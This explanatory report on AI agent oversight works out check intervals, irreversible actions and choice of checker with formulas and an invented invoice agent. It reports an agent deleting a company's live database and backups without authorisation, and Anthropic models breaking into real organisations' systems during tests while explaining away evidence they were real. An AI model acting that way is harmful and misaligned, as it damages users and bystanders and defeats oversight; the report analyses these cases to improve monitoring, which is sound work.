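It is hard to tell whether real losses compound, but records of fraud by people offer a rough test because investigators know both the loss and the duration. Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends* gives a median loss of $40,000 for frauds caught within six months and $1.12 million for those that lasted more than five years. The longer frauds cost 28 times as much, but they also lasted at least ten times as long. If the short ones typically ran for two months, they cost $20,000 a month, slightly more than the long ones did, so the figures are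 compatible with steady harm. They also compare different frauds, and someone who steals large sums may take more trouble to hide it.

A company can sometimes recover part of a fixed loss. For example, a bank may be able to freeze a transfer if the sender reports it quickly. Security Point Break (2026) reports that an FBI team handled 3,900 such cases in 2025 and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that criminals had tried to steal, or 58%. That rate is a poor guide to how much of its $20,000 the invented company could recover, because somebody noticed and reported those thefts, while the company's payment might go unquestioned for a month. Where recovery is possible, a better formula is F × (1 − r), where r is the share still recoverable when someone finds the error. A quick check can then save some of the money.

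### How many actions are irreversible

In February 2026, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, based on a random sample of 998,481 calls on its public API, which customers use to build their own products on its models. About 8,000 of those calls appeared irreversible.

Claude itself classified each call from its immediate context, and often could not tell whether an action was real or part of a test. Anthropic compared the results with internal data where it could, but privacy rules prevented its staff from reading the customers' records. Irreversible actions are also not always harmful. Anthropic gives the example of an email to a customer, which cannot be unsent but usually does no damage.

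The average is also a poor guide to any particular agent. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file. Sampling by call gives more weight to jobs with many small steps. The invoice agent makes 360 payments in 4,800 steps. If the company can't recall a payment, 7.5% of the agent's steps are irreversible, more than nine times Anthropic's figure.

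Irreversible actions can account for much of the expected loss even if they make up only 0.8% of all actions. Let q be the share of actions that are irreversible, F the cost of an error in one of them, and R the average cost of any other error. If every action is equally likely to go wrong, irreversible actions account for qF / (qF + (1 − q)R) of the expected loss. When q is 0.8%, they account for half of it if F is 124 times R. The next table uses an F of $20,000 and a cost of $400 an hour for every other error, which is a high estimate because most steps only look something up.

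| Delay before someone finds the other errors | Cost of each | Irreversible share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | $3,200 | 5% |
| 1 hour | $400 | 29% |
| 24 minutes | $160 | 50% |
| 6 minutes | $40 | 80% |

More frequent checks reduce the damage from reversible errors but not from irreversible ones. If a company already checks often, most of its remaining risk will therefore come from a few irreversible actions. It needs a gate that checks those actions before they run, instead of a shorter interval between checks.

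### Errors that announce themselves

The detection delay depends partly on whether the people affected by an error report it. A supplier will complain if the invoice agent fails to pay it, but may not notice or mention being paid twice. A company that learns of errors only from complaints will therefore conclude that its agent tends to underpay, whether or not it does.

Checks matter most for silent errors, since somebody will report the others anyway. Fraud again shows how long a problem can go unnoticed, although people try to hide fraud, unlike a faulty matching rule. In ACFE's *Reporte a las Naciones 2026* (2026), an international study of fraud inside organisations, a typical case lasted 12 months before detection, and tips uncovered 43% of cases, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. Billing schemes, the kind closest to the invoice agent's work, had a median loss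 of $90,000. Losses from the invented matching rule would reach that sum in 28 nights, and about $1.2 million if the error lasted as long as a typical fraud.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (Crane, 2026), the founder of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings and payments for car-rental firms, describes an error that was easy to notice. On the afternoon of Friday 24 April, an agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the agent deleted it in nine seconds.

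Crane alerted Railway's managers within ten minutes, but the newest backup he could find was three months old. On Saturday, customers arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

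Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Railway restored the database on Sunday, 30 minutes after its chief executive contacted Crane. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps off-site backups for disasters, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in its interface.

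At PocketOS, detection took ten minutes at most and repair took about two days. The formula for steady harm should therefore include repair time as well as detection delay. If repair takes s hours, the loss is c × (d + s). Checking the agent more often could have prevented only a few minutes of disruption, while knowing whom to call and having tested the backups could have prevented most of the weekend's disruption.

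The case also shows how hard it is to say in advance whether an action is irreversible. Railway's customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its website, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April, that deletions through the API were permanent. PocketOS's deletion nevertheless turned out to be reversible. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API, so the same command can now be undone within that period. A company should look up the undo period for each interface its agent can use, and should treat a type of action as irreversible until somebody has successfully undone an action of that type.

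### Errors that stay silent for months

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models got into the systems of real outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest of the first three incidents to April. Anthropic began to review the records of 141,006 test runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, found the three incidents the next day, and notified the organisations on 27 July. The oldest error had gone undetected for roughly 12 to 16 weeks, although finding it took about a day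 once somebody looked.

The fourth incident took longer to find. The July review used an AI agent to search the records, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across those runs in August while gathering records for METR, which is investigating the incidents independently. One of the runs contained an incident from January, which had gone undetected for six to eight months. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

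The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. If a check at the end of every run had caught the problem, it would have cut the detection delay from months to a day and a half at most. Anthropic acknowledged in July that live monitoring of the logs would have exposed the problem sooner. By September it had monitors that halt a test when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet.

Anthropic's first explanation of the incidents was another error that took time to find. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models appeared to believe their targets were simulated. In September, 41 days later, it withdrew that judgment. It now thought the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Under the first explanation, the main fix is better test environments, but under the second, training also has to change.

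One early mistake can shape the work that follows, as it did in the most worrying run, by Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic replayed the run, stopped it at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after committing to a harmful plan, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers, but by action 250 of 1,881 it did so in only about 15%. It also kept explaining away evidence that the systems were real. When Anthropic showed that evidence to fresh copies of the model one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgment for 1% of its actions.

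This is evidence that errors can build on one another, but it doesn't measure how their cost compounds. It does suggest that an agent can become less likely to correct a mistake the longer it relies on it.

### Harm to other people

In both cases, much of the harm fell on people who had not chosen to use the agent. PocketOS lost data, but the rental firms had to serve customers without booking records. In Anthropic's tests, the worst effect identified by July was access to a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations affected by the first incidents by the end of July, and neither had detected anything. The incidents had probably cost Anthropic little or nothing until it went looking, so a calculation based only on its own losses would have given it almost no reason to check.

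A deployer can even profit from an error. Suppose the invoice agent overlooks a $20,000 invoice from a small supplier for 30 days. At 5% interest, the company earns about $82 by keeping the money. If the supplier has to borrow that amount at 18%, it pays about $296 in interest, and it may lose far more if it can't pay its staff on time. The error would appear as a small gain in the company's own accounts. The company therefore needs a second column in its price list for what each error costs suppliers, customers and strangers, including those who would never find out whose agent was responsible.

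## Calculate how often to check

Checking less often costs a company less, but lets errors do more harm before anyone finds them. The total cost is lowest somewhere between constant checking and none. When an error costs money at a steady rate until someone finds it, as a wrong matching rule does, a short formula gives the cheapest interval.

### The formula

Let C be the cost of one check, r the hazard rate per hour, h the harm that an undetected error does per hour, and T the check interval in hours. Checks then cost C/T per hour. An error is equally likely to happen at any point between two checks, so it goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average and does hT/2 of harm. With r errors an hour, the total cost per hour is about

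C/T + rhT/2

A longer interval makes checks cheaper and errors more expensive. The slope of the total is −C/T² + rh/2, and the total is lowest where the slope is zero:

T = √(2C/(rh))

At this interval the company spends as much on checks as it expects to lose from errors, and the two add up to √(2Crh) per hour.

In the invoice example, the clerk found six errors in 50 hours of the agent's work. Suppose one of the six was a wrong matching rule that cost $400 an hour. The hazard rate for this kind of error is 0.02 per hour. Suppose also that the finance manager needs an hour, at $50, to look at enough payments to spot a wrong rule. The best interval is √(100/8), or about 3.5 hours, and the total cost is about $28 an hour.

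| Check interval (invented figures) | Checks, per hour | Expected harm, per hour | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $50 | $4 | $54 |
| 2 hours | $25 | $8 | $33 |
| 3.5 hours | $14 | $14 | $28 |
| 8 hours (one night) | $6 | $32 | $38 |
| 24 hours (three nights) | $2 | $96 | $98 |

The total changes slowly near the minimum. An interval twice or half as long as the best one costs only 25% more, so the company can round to a convenient time. Checking every four hours, in the middle and at the end of each night, brings the total to $28.50 an hour. The check in the middle of the night cuts the expected harm from $256 a night to $128, so it would be worth doing even if the company had to pay somebody $100 to come in for it.

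### What the formula assumes

- A check costs the same however much work it covers. If the manager read every payment at a minute each, checking would cost $37.50 an hour at any interval, and she might as well read each payment as soon as the agent made it. When a check has a fixed part and a part that grows with the work, only the fixed part belongs in C.
- The hazard rate is constant, and rT is small. For the invoice agent rT is 0.07, so there is about a 7% chance of an error between two checks. When rT is large, several errors can overlap. The formula adds up their harm, which is too pessimistic if a second wrong rule does no further damage. At 0.07 the difference is only about 2%.
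- An undetected error does the same amount of harm every hour.
- The error persists until a check finds it. If suppliers complained or the agent corrected itself, the company could check less often.
- The check finds every error and takes no time.
- Somebody stops the harm as soon as the check finds it. Slow repairs make errors more expensive but don't change the best interval, because each hour of repair adds rh, or $8, to the hourly cost however often the company checks. One-off irreversible losses also add only a constant.

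### Longer runs and faster agents

If a wrong rule cost $1,600 an hour instead of $400, the best interval between checks would halve, to about 1.8 hours, and the total cost would double. The formula divides by the square root of the hourly cost, so quadrupling that cost halves the interval.

Expected harm grows with the square of a run's length. A run of T hours has an average of rT errors, which last an average of T/2 hours each, so the expected harm is rhT²/2. This is $256 for an eight-hour run. It is four times as much, $1,024, for a 16-hour run, because there are twice as many errors and each goes unnoticed for twice as long. The expected harm per hour doubles, from $32 to $64.

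The version of the agent with four subagents works eight times as fast, so r rises to 0.16 and h to $3,200. The best interval falls to 27 minutes, but both versions make about 159 payments between checks. A limit set in payments or steps therefore stays correct when an agent speeds up, while a limit set in hours has to be recalculated.

The square root also limits how much longer a more reliable agent should run between checks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers to relax approval requirements when performance data show that an agent is reliable. But under the formula, an agent that makes a quarter as many errors should run only twice as long between checks.

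### Checks that miss some errors

Suppose a check has a catch rate of d, and each check has the same chance of finding the error whether or not earlier checks missed it. The error waits T/2 hours on average for the first check. It then survives an average of 1/d − 1 checks, each of which adds another T hours. The mean detection delay is T/2 + T(1/d − 1), or T(1/d − 1/2), and the best interval becomes

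T = √(C/(rh(1/d − 1/2)))

When d is 1, this is the original formula.

| Catch rate | Best interval | Mean detection delay | Total cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 hours | 1.8 hours | $28 |
| 90% | 3.2 hours | 2.0 hours | $31 |
| 70% | 2.6 hours | 2.4 hours | $39 |
| 50% | 2.0 hours | 3.1 hours | $49 |
| 20% | 1.2 hours | 5.3 hours | $85 |

Checking more often makes up for only part of a poor catch rate. If the company kept its 3.5-hour interval with a $50 check that catches half of errors, it would pay $57 an hour. Shortening the interval to two hours would save $8 an hour, while a perfect check at the same price would save $28. A perfect check would be a better buy than the $50 check as long as it cost less than $150.

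Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, derived an equivalent formula for machines whose failures show up only on inspection. They also solved one case precisely, in which an inspection costs 10, an undetected failure costs 4 per unit of time, the hazard rate is 0.02 and each inspection misses 10% of failures. The best plan is to inspect after 15.1 units of time and then every 13.4. The formula gives a similar, constant interval of 14.3. The first interval in the best plan is longer because the machine is certainly working at the start, whereas after a clean inspection it may have a failure that the inspector missed. An agent that has just passed an imperfect check may also have an undetected failure.

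The formula doesn't hold when a check misses the same kind of error every time. Suppose the manager always spots a rule that accepts invoices 10% too high, but never spots one that ignores discounts, because she compares payments with the invoices and not with the contracts. If the two errors are equally common, her catch rate is 50%. But she will miss the discount error every time she checks, so it will last until somebody does a different kind of check.

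Safety engineers have a formula that separates the failures a routine test can reveal from those it can't. According to *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime*, a paper from the industrial control company Yokogawa, the first kind lasts half a test interval on average and the second lasts half the device's lifetime. Suppose an auditor compares the company's payments with its contracts every 20 nights, or 160 running hours. The errors that the manager's checks can't reveal then last 80 hours on average and cost 0.01 × $400 × 80, or $320 an hour, assuming that two wrong rules do twice the harm of one. Her checks can't reduce this sum. Because they now prevent only half as much harm as perfect checks would, her best interval lengthens to five hours.

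A catch rate of 50% can therefore mean an interval of two hours at a cost of $49 an hour, or five hours at $340 an hour. To find out which applies, the company can give the manager the same payments to check again, without telling her that she has seen them before, and see whether she finds errors she missed the first time. If she doesn't, the company needs a different kind of check rather than more frequent checks.

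The catch rate can also fall when checks become more frequent. According to *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a study of people who approve coding agents' actions, reviewers tire, so sending them more actions can reduce safety. The same could happen with regular checks. If halving the interval from two hours to one cut the manager's catch rate from 50% to 25%, the mean detection delay would rise from 3 hours to 3.5, and the company would pay twice as much for checks.

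### The same calculation in older engineering

Computer operators have used this formula for half a century to decide how often to save the state of a long computation. After a crash, the computation restarts from the last save, so saving more often takes more time but leaves less work to repeat. *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (Young, 1974) gives the best interval between saves as the square root of 2 × the saving time × the mean time between failures. This is the check formula with C as the saving time, 1/r as the mean time between failures, and h equal to one, because each hour since the last save adds an hour of work to repeat. For an IBM 360/50 installation where a save took 15 seconds and jobs failed every 14.72 hours on average, Young calculated an interval of about 21 minutes.

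*A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (Daly, 2006) tested this simple approach against a simulated 500-hour computation in which each save took five minutes and each restart ten. When the machine failed once a day on average, the simple model agreed well with the simulation. At one failure every six hours the model was starting to become inaccurate, and at one every 15 minutes it didn't work at all. With daily failures, the best interval between saves was 117 minutes, or 8% of the mean time between failures. The invoice agent's 3.5 hours is 7% of its 50 hours between wrong rules, so the simple formula should work there too.

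Daly's fuller model also shows that restart time doesn't affect the best interval, just as repair time doesn't for the invoice agent.

Young assumed that the operator notices a failure almost immediately, as with a crash, but an agent's error can go unnoticed. Any save made after a silent error contains the error too, so going back to that save doesn't help. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) finds that Young's formula remains a good approximation as long as the detection delay is short compared with the time between errors. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) finds that when detection takes longer than the interval between saves, it is best to lengthen the interval to slightly more than the detection delay. The two results may differ because of how many old saves each assumes the operator keeps. However often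 it checks, a company whose agent edits records should keep backups from before the earliest error it might still discover.

The theory of inspection is closer to the problem of checking an agent, because it deals with failures that nobody notices until an inspection. In the standard model, by the mathematicians Barlow and Proschan and their colleagues, each inspection has a fixed cost and an undetected failure costs a fixed sum per hour. The model doesn't need a constant hazard rate. In an example worked through by Kaio and Osaki, the hazard starts at zero and rises, and the best schedule has its first inspection after 123 units of time and the next three at gaps of 77, 70 and 67.

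Finding the exact schedule takes trial and error, but Kaio and Osaki's approximation is easy to calculate. They use the ordinary formula with the hazard rate at each moment, and in their example the resulting schedule costs less than 0.5% more than the exact one. The approximation is helpful for agents because nobody has settled whether their hazard rate rises or falls during a run. If the invoice agent's hazard rate rose from 0.01 per hour early in a long run to 0.04 later, the best interval would shrink from 5 hours to 2.5. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives exact schedules for inspections that take time and sometimes miss failures, for any pattern of failures.

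IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, uses the same half-interval to estimate the probability that a safety device will fail when needed. An emergency shutdown valve may sit unused for years, and if it jams, nobody knows until a test or an emergency. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, explain that such a failure lasts on average half the interval between tests, plus the repair time. The average probability that the valve fails when needed is therefore about the rate of undetected failures times half the interval. A valve that jams once in 100 years and is tested every year would fail in about 0.5% of emergencies.

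With this relation, the engineer chooses an acceptable probability of failure and calculates the interval from it, without using prices. For the invoice agent, rT/2 is the share of running time during which a wrong rule is in force. With checks every 3.5 hours, that share is 3.5%. To reduce it to 1%, the company would have to check every hour, which would raise the total cost from $28 to $54 an hour.

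### Recent work on AI agents

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory of saved states to AI models. In its version, a program checks the model's work every k steps and, if it finds an error, sends the model back to the last correct point. If the model makes an error in a fraction ε of steps and a check takes as much work as c steps, the best k is about √(c/ε). The factor of two is missing because the model has to redo the whole segment wherever in it the error occurred, instead of half of it on average.

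They tested this with GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 arithmetic steps, and the model made an error on 4.9% of steps. When a check took as much work as one, four or 16 steps, their theory predicted that checking every four, eight or 16 steps, respectively, would take the least work of the intervals they tried. The measurements agreed each time. When a check took as much work as one step, they predicted work equal to 24.4 steps per chain and measured 24.2.

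The experiment shows that the square-root rule can work for a current AI model under favourable conditions. A program could recognise every error, fixing an error only meant repeating some computation, and the chains were short. But Zhao and colleagues found that some points in a chain produced far more errors than others, whereas the rule assumes a constant error rate. They also proved that if the work needed for a check is proportional to the number of steps it covers, the best plan is to check after every step.

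Equal intervals may be wrong for work that builds towards a single product. In *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, Luo and Ding (2026) studied agents that write a literature review or build a web page in stages while a person reviews the draft a limited number of times. They concluded that the gaps between reviews should never shrink, so that most reviews come early. This result depends on the assumption that later reviews take more effort, because the reviewer has more to read. If every review took the same effort, their model would space them evenly up to the last one. Checking the invoice agent takes the same effort at any point in the night, so equal intervals suit it better.

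Another approach is to choose what share of an agent's actions to review. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) compare the cost of reviewing an action with the expected harm of leaving it unreviewed. If the harm from each action is independent of the others, it is best to review every action when the expected harm exceeds the cost of a review, and none otherwise. Reviewing only some actions makes sense only when errors spread through other unreviewed actions, so that each additional unreviewed action adds more harm than the last.

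Darapaneni and colleagues then calculate some examples using an assumed rate at which errors spread. When the expected harm of an action is 80% of the review cost, the company should leave 8% of actions unreviewed. For a low-stakes agent, whose expected harm they describe as a third of the review cost, they give 78%. Their formula gives 67% for that level of harm, and 78% only when the harm is 30% of the review cost, so small changes in the estimate noticeably change the result. They acknowledge that nobody has estimated these quantities for a real agent. Their model is useful mainly for explaining why a company might review some actions and not others, which the interval formula doesn't address because it treats all the work between two checks alike.

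### When the hazard rate is uncertain

The invented company's hazard rate of 0.02 per hour comes from one wrong matching rule in 50 hours. With only one error, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0005 to 0.11 per hour, so the best check interval could be anywhere from 1.5 to 22 hours. The next table shows what happens if the company checks every 3.5 hours but the true rate is ten times lower or higher than estimated.

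| True hazard rate per hour | Best interval | Cost per hour at the best interval | Cost per hour when checking every 3.5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 11.2 hours | $9 | $16 |
| 0.02 | 3.5 hours | $28 | $28 |
| 0.2 | 1.1 hours | $89 | $156 |

An estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten changes the interval between checks by a factor of 3.2 and raises the cost by 74%. That percentage is the same whether the estimate is too high or too low, but the company wastes $7 an hour if the agent is better than estimated and $66 an hour if it is worse.

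A company that is unsure of the hazard rate should therefore check more often than its best guess suggests. Expected harm is proportional to the hazard rate, so the company should use the average of the possible rates in the formula, not the middle one. If the three rates in the table are equally likely, the average is 0.074 and the best interval is 1.8 hours, about half as long as for the middle rate. A company that can't say how likely each rate is could instead minimise the worst-case cost. Keller's *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* gives a solution of this kind.

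The formula uses only the product of the hazard rate and the harm, so an error in either estimate has the same effect. If both estimates are ten times too low, the company's interval will be ten times too long and its costs will be five times as high as necessary. The company can correct the hazard rate as its checks find more of the agent's mistakes, but it may never discover that it has underestimated the harm to suppliers.

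### When to use a fixed limit instead

The formula minimises average cost, which makes sense only for losses the company can afford repeatedly. With perfect checks every 3.5 hours, a single wrong rule can cost up to $1,400. If the company can't afford to lose more than $1,000 to one error, it should check at least every 2.5 hours ($1,000 divided by $400 an hour). The total cost would be $30 an hour, only $2 above the minimum.

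A limit like this is much more expensive to meet when checks miss errors. If each check catches half of them, three checks still miss one error in eight. To have at least a 95% chance of finding an error within 2.5 hours, the company would need five checks in that time, or one every half hour, at a total cost of $106 an hour. The company would do better to improve the check or limit how much money the agent can pay out before somebody looks.

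The formula can't give a useful answer for some catastrophic errors, because the interval would depend almost entirely on a guess. An error that has never happened has no measured hazard rate, and a sample of a few thousand invoices is too small to distinguish a chance of one in a million from one in ten thousand.

When harm compounds, the time between checks needs a fixed limit because a poorly chosen interval becomes much more expensive. Suppose the wrong account code initially costs $100 and that cost doubles every night. With the same check cost and hazard rate as before, the cheapest plan is to check about every two nights, at a total of roughly $7 an hour. Checking every nine nights would cost about $165 an hour, almost all of it from harm. If harm grew steadily instead, an interval 4.5 times too long would slightly more than double the total. The company can calculate the best interval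 if it knows the doubling time, but it rarely will, so a limit of one or two times the shortest plausible doubling time is safer.

Some harms, such as an injury or the exposure of someone's medical records, can't be given a defensible price. For these, a regulator can borrow the method of IEC 61508 and choose p, the largest acceptable share of running time in which an undetected error may be present. If checks find every error, the longest permissible interval between checks is 2p/r, where r is the hazard rate. Unlike the cost formula, this one has no square root, so doubling the hazard rate halves the interval. The law can also forbid unreviewed actions. Darapaneni and colleagues read European data protection law as forbidding unreviewed decisions that have legal effects on a person, and they require a review of every such decision, whatever it costs.

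## Choose who or what does the checking

The best check interval depends on what a check costs and how many errors it finds, and both depend on the checker. To check its invoice agent, the invented company can use the finance manager, a program that tests payments against fixed rules, or a separate AI model that reviews them. It could also rely on the agent's own report of the night's work, which is tempting because it costs almost nothing, but isn't an independent check.

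| Checker | Catch rate | Cost per payment (invented) | Stamina | Independence from the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | Low for quick approvals, better for slow reviews | 83 cents | Falls with repetition | High, unless she relies on the agent's summary |
| Automated test | Near 100% for errors its rules cover, zero for others | Under 1 cent | Constant | High, if the agent can't see or change the rules |
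| Separate AI reviewer | High for plainly dangerous actions, uncertain for subtle mistakes | 5 cents | Constant over a long session | Limited, if it uses the same or a similar model |
| Agent's own report | Low for mistakes the agent hasn't recognised | Almost nothing | May fall during a long run | None |

### People and an AI checker on the same commands

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked most users to approve commands before it ran them. Anthropic then made *auto mode* the default for individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, allows or blocks each action that could do real damage. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment behind the change.

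A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the text of the prompt had changed. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%).

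Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier caught 943 commands and missed 110. Adding a person to the classifier therefore raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

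The testers also blocked only 5.2% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 14.6% of those it blocked. If the two sets of misses had been unrelated, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses instead of six. A few hard commands could explain this, since Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers may have grown tired, or they may have come to expect harmless commands after seeing so many. Those who saw the most prompts may also have clicked through them fastest. But fatigue can't be the main problem, because even fresh testers missed about five in six dangerous commands.

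The experiment has several limits. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command and may not have known what was normal. The results cover only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. False alarms seem rare, though. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by the company's employees. Judging one planted command also takes only seconds, so the experiment is poor evidence of how well somebody would review a night's finished work.

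Real users approve 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because most prompts are harmless. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Even if they simply want something different, they seem to have read the plans. People may therefore be more useful making a few large decisions than hundreds of small ones.

### The comparison in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

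This doesn't show that auto mode prevented harm. Users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval because their systems were easier to damage. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, including 60 with serious harm, and the systems flagged all 60. If they flagged 950 sessions in total in manual mode and 2,500 in auto mode, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally safe. That could happen if a blocked command made a session look suspicious. To measure the effect, Anthropic would have to assign the mode at random and count the harm in all sessions.

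### People reviewing finished work

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) treats auditing an agent's finished work and monitoring it live as separate practices. Someone who is bad at approving commands might still be good at auditing. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people judge finished code. In the study, 36 people who could program in Python each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it broke a requirement but passed the supplied tests. The participants knew these tests covered only basic functions, but they still resolved only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). The rate varied from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

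Participants' confidence was a very poor guide to whether they had missed a defect. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. The time they spent was a better guide. They averaged 10.8 minutes when they caught the defect and 5.8 when they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went on fixing it. Advanced programmers caught 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but these groups had only seven and six members. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

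The catch rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three. Participants had seen the results of their earlier work by then, so feedback may have helped, but practice may have too. A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This difference is weak evidence because there were so few cases.

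The 39% isn't directly comparable with the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, because the people, the errors and the time available all differed. Still, it is a reason for the invented company not to judge the finance manager's catch rate by her confidence. If she gets through a night's payments in half her usual time, someone should check them again.

### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

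In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) blame much of this on how developers design and deploy agents. They argue that an agent produces plans, tool calls and results faster than its supervisor can follow, so the supervisor takes shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. The agent also does the work that used to keep the supervisor in practice, so when something unusual happens, the supervisor has less skill and knows less about the situation than someone who had been doing the job.

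In *Ironies of automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose the skills and awareness they need to take over from it, so they are least prepared in the rare emergencies when they are most needed. Mitchell and colleagues add a problem specific to AI. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward agents for confident, easily skimmed summaries.

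Their evidence that people monitor reliable systems badly comes from research on older forms of automation. Their evidence that AI agents erode skill is thinner, and includes programmers' own accounts and an early study of brain activity in people writing essays with a chatbot. The falling catch rate in Anthropic's experiment doesn't show skill loss, because it fell within one session, while people lose skills over months. A better test would measure the same reviewers' catch rates before and after a year of supervising agents.

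Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for both developers and the companies that use agents:

- Reviewers record their own answer before they see the agent's.
- Before a consequential action, the software asks what the approval rests on.
- The agent presents a complete unit of work for review, so that people can judge related actions together.
- The company plants known errors, and gives reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training.
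- Reviewers take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the work without AI.
- Nobody reviews work from which they benefit, and the company doesn't set reviewers targets for volume.

At the invented company, the manager could work out the amount owed on each of ten invoices before looking at what the agent paid. That takes time, and people may dislike it. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users prefer systems that don't make them think harder. They also acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may learn to satisfy the measurements without reviewing any better.

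One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions the user is responsible for. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but people seldom study explanations closely, and a wrong one can mislead them further.

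Anthropic's answer is to replace routine approval with automatic checks. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automatic checks for anything that doesn't need judgment, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The two differ mainly over which human reviewers to compare with automatic checks. Anthropic used people who click through ordinary prompts, as many users do. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the prompts partly cause this behaviour and that better design could change it.

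The experiment can't settle this because it tested only one design. But it shows that breaks and rotation would not be enough for approval prompts, since even a tester who stayed as alert as they were at the start would catch only 17% of dangerous commands. Replacing routine approvals with automatic checks is therefore reasonable. However, this makes Bainbridge's problem worse, because the manager will see only the few cases the automatic checks refer to her. She should keep processing some invoices by hand so that she can still recognise a wrong one.

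### Automated tests

A test applies a fixed rule, such as "no two payments may have the same supplier and invoice number". It can check every payment without becoming less accurate. It catches nearly all the errors its rules cover and none of the others. A rule can also contain the same mistake as the agent. If the agent wrongly accepts any invoice within 10% of the purchase order, a test with the same tolerance would pass every overpayment that results.

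Tests can't find a problem that nobody thought to test for. In a study from August 2025, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 programming tasks from two large open-source projects. The model passed the tests written by the projects' developers in 38% of runs. METR then examined 15 of the results by hand, and none was ready to use, including the four that had passed every test. One of those four didn't do its main job correctly, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each of the four usable. Current agents are far more capable, but tests still have this limit.

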